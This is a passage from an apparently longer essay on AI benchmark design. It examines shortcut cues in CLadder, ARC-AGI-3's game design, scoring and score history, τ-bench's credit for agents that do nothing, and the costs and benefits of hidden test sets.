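Clarke and colleagues report that an independent audit of word patterns, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, found CLadder among the benchmarks least susceptible to shortcuts. But the audit's classifier counts words and word pairs, so it cannot easily detect the rule for average treatment effects, which depends on which of two numbers is larger. Changing the nouns also leaves the relation between those numbers intact.

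### Three remedies

One of the three ways forward that Clarke and colleagues suggest is to make the generator so faithful to the real world that any patterns a model learns from it also hold outside the test. They think this is unlikely to succeed unless real systems produce the data. CLadder's designers could make a more modest improvement by including many more confounded questions, balanced so that comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer only half the time. They could also vary the answers to the collider-bias questions. Chen, Chen and Lu did something similar with a test set that contains only questions requiring backdoor adjustment.

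Another option is to keep the generator and all its output private, as the organisers of some causal inference competitions have done, so that models could not learn its patterns in training. But outsiders could not then inspect the generator, and Clarke and colleagues found several of CLadder's flaws by reading its code. Models could also still use rules that don't require having seen the test, such as comparing two percentages.

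If neither is practical, they recommend always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public data. This comparison matters for CLadder, where GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning scored 84%, below the random forest's 87%. GPT-5.5 with reasoning made 60% fewer errors than the forest.

Results for such a baseline should be reported by question type, because the forest is useless on the deterministic counterfactuals and perfect on the collider-bias questions, and an overall figure obscures this. The comparison is also demanding for a model that has never seen the generator, since the forest has trained on thousands of the generator's questions. A model that scores below the forest may still be reasoning, but its score alone is poor evidence of that.

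## Interactive environments: ARC-AGI-3 and τ-bench

One remedy suggested for CLadder was to keep the generator private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on abstract puzzles, has similarly published only 25 of the 135 small video games in ARC-AGI-3. The scoring in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, sometimes gave credit to an agent that did nothing, a problem that secrecy would not have solved.

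### What models had learned from the earlier puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Models receive the grids as arrays of numbers, with one number for each of ten colours. People wrote the puzzles by hand, each with its own rule. Official scores come from unpublished puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format.

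*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that these precautions work less well than they did. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on the puzzles, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours in ARC's pictures, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Even a model that knew the ten colours would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly, so Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC material in training.

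That is not surprising, since hundreds of the puzzles are public, and knowing the colours doesn't help anyone find a rule. The Foundation is more worried that the hidden puzzles were too similar to the public ones. A developer could have a model write new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on them, perhaps by the million. This would be generator exposure. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. The colour names are good evidence of exposure but almost no help in measuring its effect, and Chollet and colleagues cannot tell how much it raised scores.

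### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the new design. On each turn, the model receives a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter. The prompt says that this is a game and that the goal is to win, without explaining the controls or what counts as winning.

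The player therefore has to work out which shapes respond to the keys, what the other shapes do and what ends a level, and then plan how to get there. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned so far.

A small studio designed the ARC-AGI-3 games one by one, whereas most of the tests in earlier sections come from a generator. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as pictures of keys, and the designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

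The designers also ran a shortcut baseline, a program that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps. They intended random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed some lucky wins on the tutorials. (It solves the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.) This check rules out blind luck but not every simple strategy. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and favoured those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games without trying to infer the goal.

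The 135 games fall into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration and outside research |
| Semi-private | 55 | The Foundation's tests of commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The prize competition |

The split between public and private games is the main response to what happened with the earlier puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so training a model on thousands of imitations of the public games would cover much less of the test. The Foundation also does not count public scores as official. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

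### Counting moves against people

Finishing a level is not enough for a good score, because the model also has to be economical with its actions. *Schema* (2026) sets out the formula. If the human baseline for level l is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level score is

s = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A model that needs 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets 25%. At 100 actions it would get 4%, and the Foundation ends the attempt there, at five times the baseline. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives the maximum as 115%.)

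Later levels count for more. For a game with L levels, of which the model completes the first k, the score is

min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l , Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l·sₗ ) / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l.

In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so a model that completes the first three levels and then gets stuck can score at most 6/21, or 29%. The first term prevents the model from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the easy ones.

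The human baseline comes from members of the public who played each game once, without instructions, at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. On at least one level, though, a lucky early choice could give that player a result that less lucky players couldn't match. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would no longer spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. The two changes raised scores by about half a point.

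The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. In its published results for the public games, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) ended with the game solved. Only 2 of 12 players finished the game sp80. The baseline for each level also includes only players who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means matching the typical successful player on every level, which is a much higher standard than the average person's performance, especially as the private games are harder.

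### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The launch scores are from *ARC-AGI-3* and the rest are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10 |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20 |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
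| September | GPT-6 | 99.95 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |

Part of the rise comes from a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

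OpenAI had pressed for this in July, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official set-up understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one public game, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the Foundation later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on the level of reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored above 96% at every level and 99.9% at best.

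The launch scores therefore probably reflected more than an inability to understand new games, and *ARC-AGI-3* contains weak evidence of this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of the game tr87 with no special harness, and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that a harness tuned to familiar games does not help with unfamiliar ones. But the harness builders had worked with three other games, not tr87, so the benefit sometimes carries over to unfamiliar games and sometimes doesn't.

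The harness explains only part of the improvement, though. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. At launch, models also had to rely on what they wrote in their replies, and none exceeded 0.5%.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A simple search strategy would have wasted too many moves to produce the recent scores. The model also wrote notes on the objects, rules and planned moves in a shorthand it made up for each game. This is strong evidence that current models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game and use them to plan.

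It is harder to know how unfamiliar the games still were to GPT-6. The Foundation tries to keep systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect the training data of closed models, and the public games had been available for more than five months when GPT-6 came out. Practice on imitations could teach a model to test each key first, or to expect later levels to build on earlier ones, but it would help less with discovering the rules of a particular private game. The Foundation, which is now developing ARC-AGI-4, doesn't treat the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

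### τ-bench: a customer, a database and a policy

τ-bench tests whether an agent can deal with a customer while following a company's rules. As Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe it, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for reading and changing a database and a written policy to follow. The tasks come from online retail and an airline.

In a typical task, a customer might ask to cancel a flight when the policy allows cancellations only within a day of booking. The agent has to ask for the booking number, look up the booking, check the date against the policy, and either cancel the flight or refuse. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the goal state that the designers recorded for the task, and the agent passes if they match.

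This is a sensible way to score a conversation, because two good agents may use different words and ask questions in a different order but should end up with the same booking. The program doesn't need a person or another language model to judge the dialogue.

Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether agents were reliable. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts. For a task that it solves with probability p, this is

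pass^k = pᵏ,

and the benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves half the tasks every time and never solves the others has a pass^8 of 50%. An agent that has an even chance on every task also averages 50% on single attempts, but its pass^8 is only 0.4%. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. Some of this inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, who won't behave identically each time.

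### Credit for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes on requests that an agent should not or cannot fulfil. If the policy forbids a cancellation, for example, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that never replies achieves the same outcome as one that explains the rule and refuses.

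The score of an agent that does nothing is simply the share of tasks whose goal state equals the starting state. Call this share q. If an agent makes no unwanted changes on those tasks and solves a fraction r of the others, it scores

q + (1 − q)·r.

Suppose q is 30%. An agent that can carry out only 30% of the requests that need action would score a respectable-looking 51%, while an agent that did nothing would score 30%. An agent that attempts every request and sometimes breaks the rules could rank below one that usually gives up.

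The reliability measure makes this worse, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result on every attempt. The idle agent in this example would have a pass^8 of 30%, the same as its score on a single attempt. If 30% of retail tasks could also be passed by doing nothing, an idle agent would outscore GPT-4o, whose pass^8 on retail tasks is under 25%.

The easiest fix is to run an idle agent and publish its score alongside the others, as with any shortcut baseline. Subtracting q from an agent's score and dividing by 1 − q, as Cohen's kappa does to correct for guessing, recovers the 30% in the example. Dropping the impossible tasks would also remove the unearned credit, but the benchmark would then no longer test whether an agent knows when to refuse. It would be better to keep them and also check that the agent told the customer why the request was refused. Designers could also pair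 each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An idle agent would then score zero, much as models that ignored the door in GridToM failed when they had to get both versions right.

The audit also found that SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix faults in software, has too few test cases to catch every wrong fix. Such flaws can make benchmark scores wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, so a reported score of 40% might correspond to a true score of 20%. The researchers turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark with particularly complicated scoring, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

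These errors can also act in the opposite direction, as the harness did for ARC-AGI-3. In both benchmarks, the problem was in the setup around the tasks, so new tasks alone would not have fixed it. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, adds 114 telecommunications tasks in which the customer also has tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The agent may have to guide the customer through fixing a technical fault. An idle agent should get no credit on a task that requires the fault to be fixed by the end, but running one is still the easiest way to check.

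### The price of a hidden test set

A hidden test set protects most directly against contamination, because nobody can train on items they have never had. It protects against both exact and semantic duplicates if the hidden items differ enough from the public ones. It also requires less trust in developers than the unseen split of a public benchmark does.

Even so, testing a commercial model means sending the items to its developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain any data from the tests, but it acknowledges that some risk remains, so it also keeps a fully private set. The prize competition uses that set and requires programs to run without internet access, which excludes commercial models. Commercial models, whose training data outsiders know least about, are therefore tested on the less secure games. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition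 on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, but this was a different system under different limits, so the result is not a check on the commercial models' scores.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for cues, as it would if CLadder's generator were private. The unearned credit in τ-bench might have lasted longer if nobody but its designers could see the tasks. ARC Prize has an academic panel that validates its testing methods. This helps, but a review of procedures may not reveal a cue inside a game. An independent auditor could run simple strategies on the private games under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the scores.

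Researchers without access have to use the public games, despite their weaknesses. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 98.98% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that has models write a program for each game's rules, test it and plan with it. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model and kept the better score, which favours lucky runs. A program that replays human moves gets 100% on the public games, so a public score cannot establish that the harness is as good as they say, though it may well be.

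Comparing public and hidden scores doesn't help much to detect contamination either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. A similar gap between GSM8K and GSM1K would suggest contamination, because GSM1K was meant to be as difficult as GSM8K. ARC-AGI-3's private games are harder by design, so difficulty alone could explain the gap. Making the hidden games more different from the public ones improves the test of generalisation, but it also makes the gap weaker evidence of contamination.

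Finally, every score on a hidden test set reveals a little about that set. In the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about ten per team. If a team tested ten versions of a program on 120 puzzles, and each version had a true accuracy of 20%, the standard deviation of each score would be 3.7 points. If the scores were independent, the best would be about 5.6 points too high on average. The team would see nearly 26% and might conclude that it had made progress. Versions of one program tend to fail on the same puzzles, which makes the effect smaller, but it grows with the number of attempts.

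The competition guarded against this by using two hidden sets of puzzles. Teams saw their scores on the semi-private set during the contest, but ARC Prize chose the winners by their results on the fully private set, where a version that had only been lucky on the semi-private set would have no advantage. Teams had to share their solutions before learning their private results.
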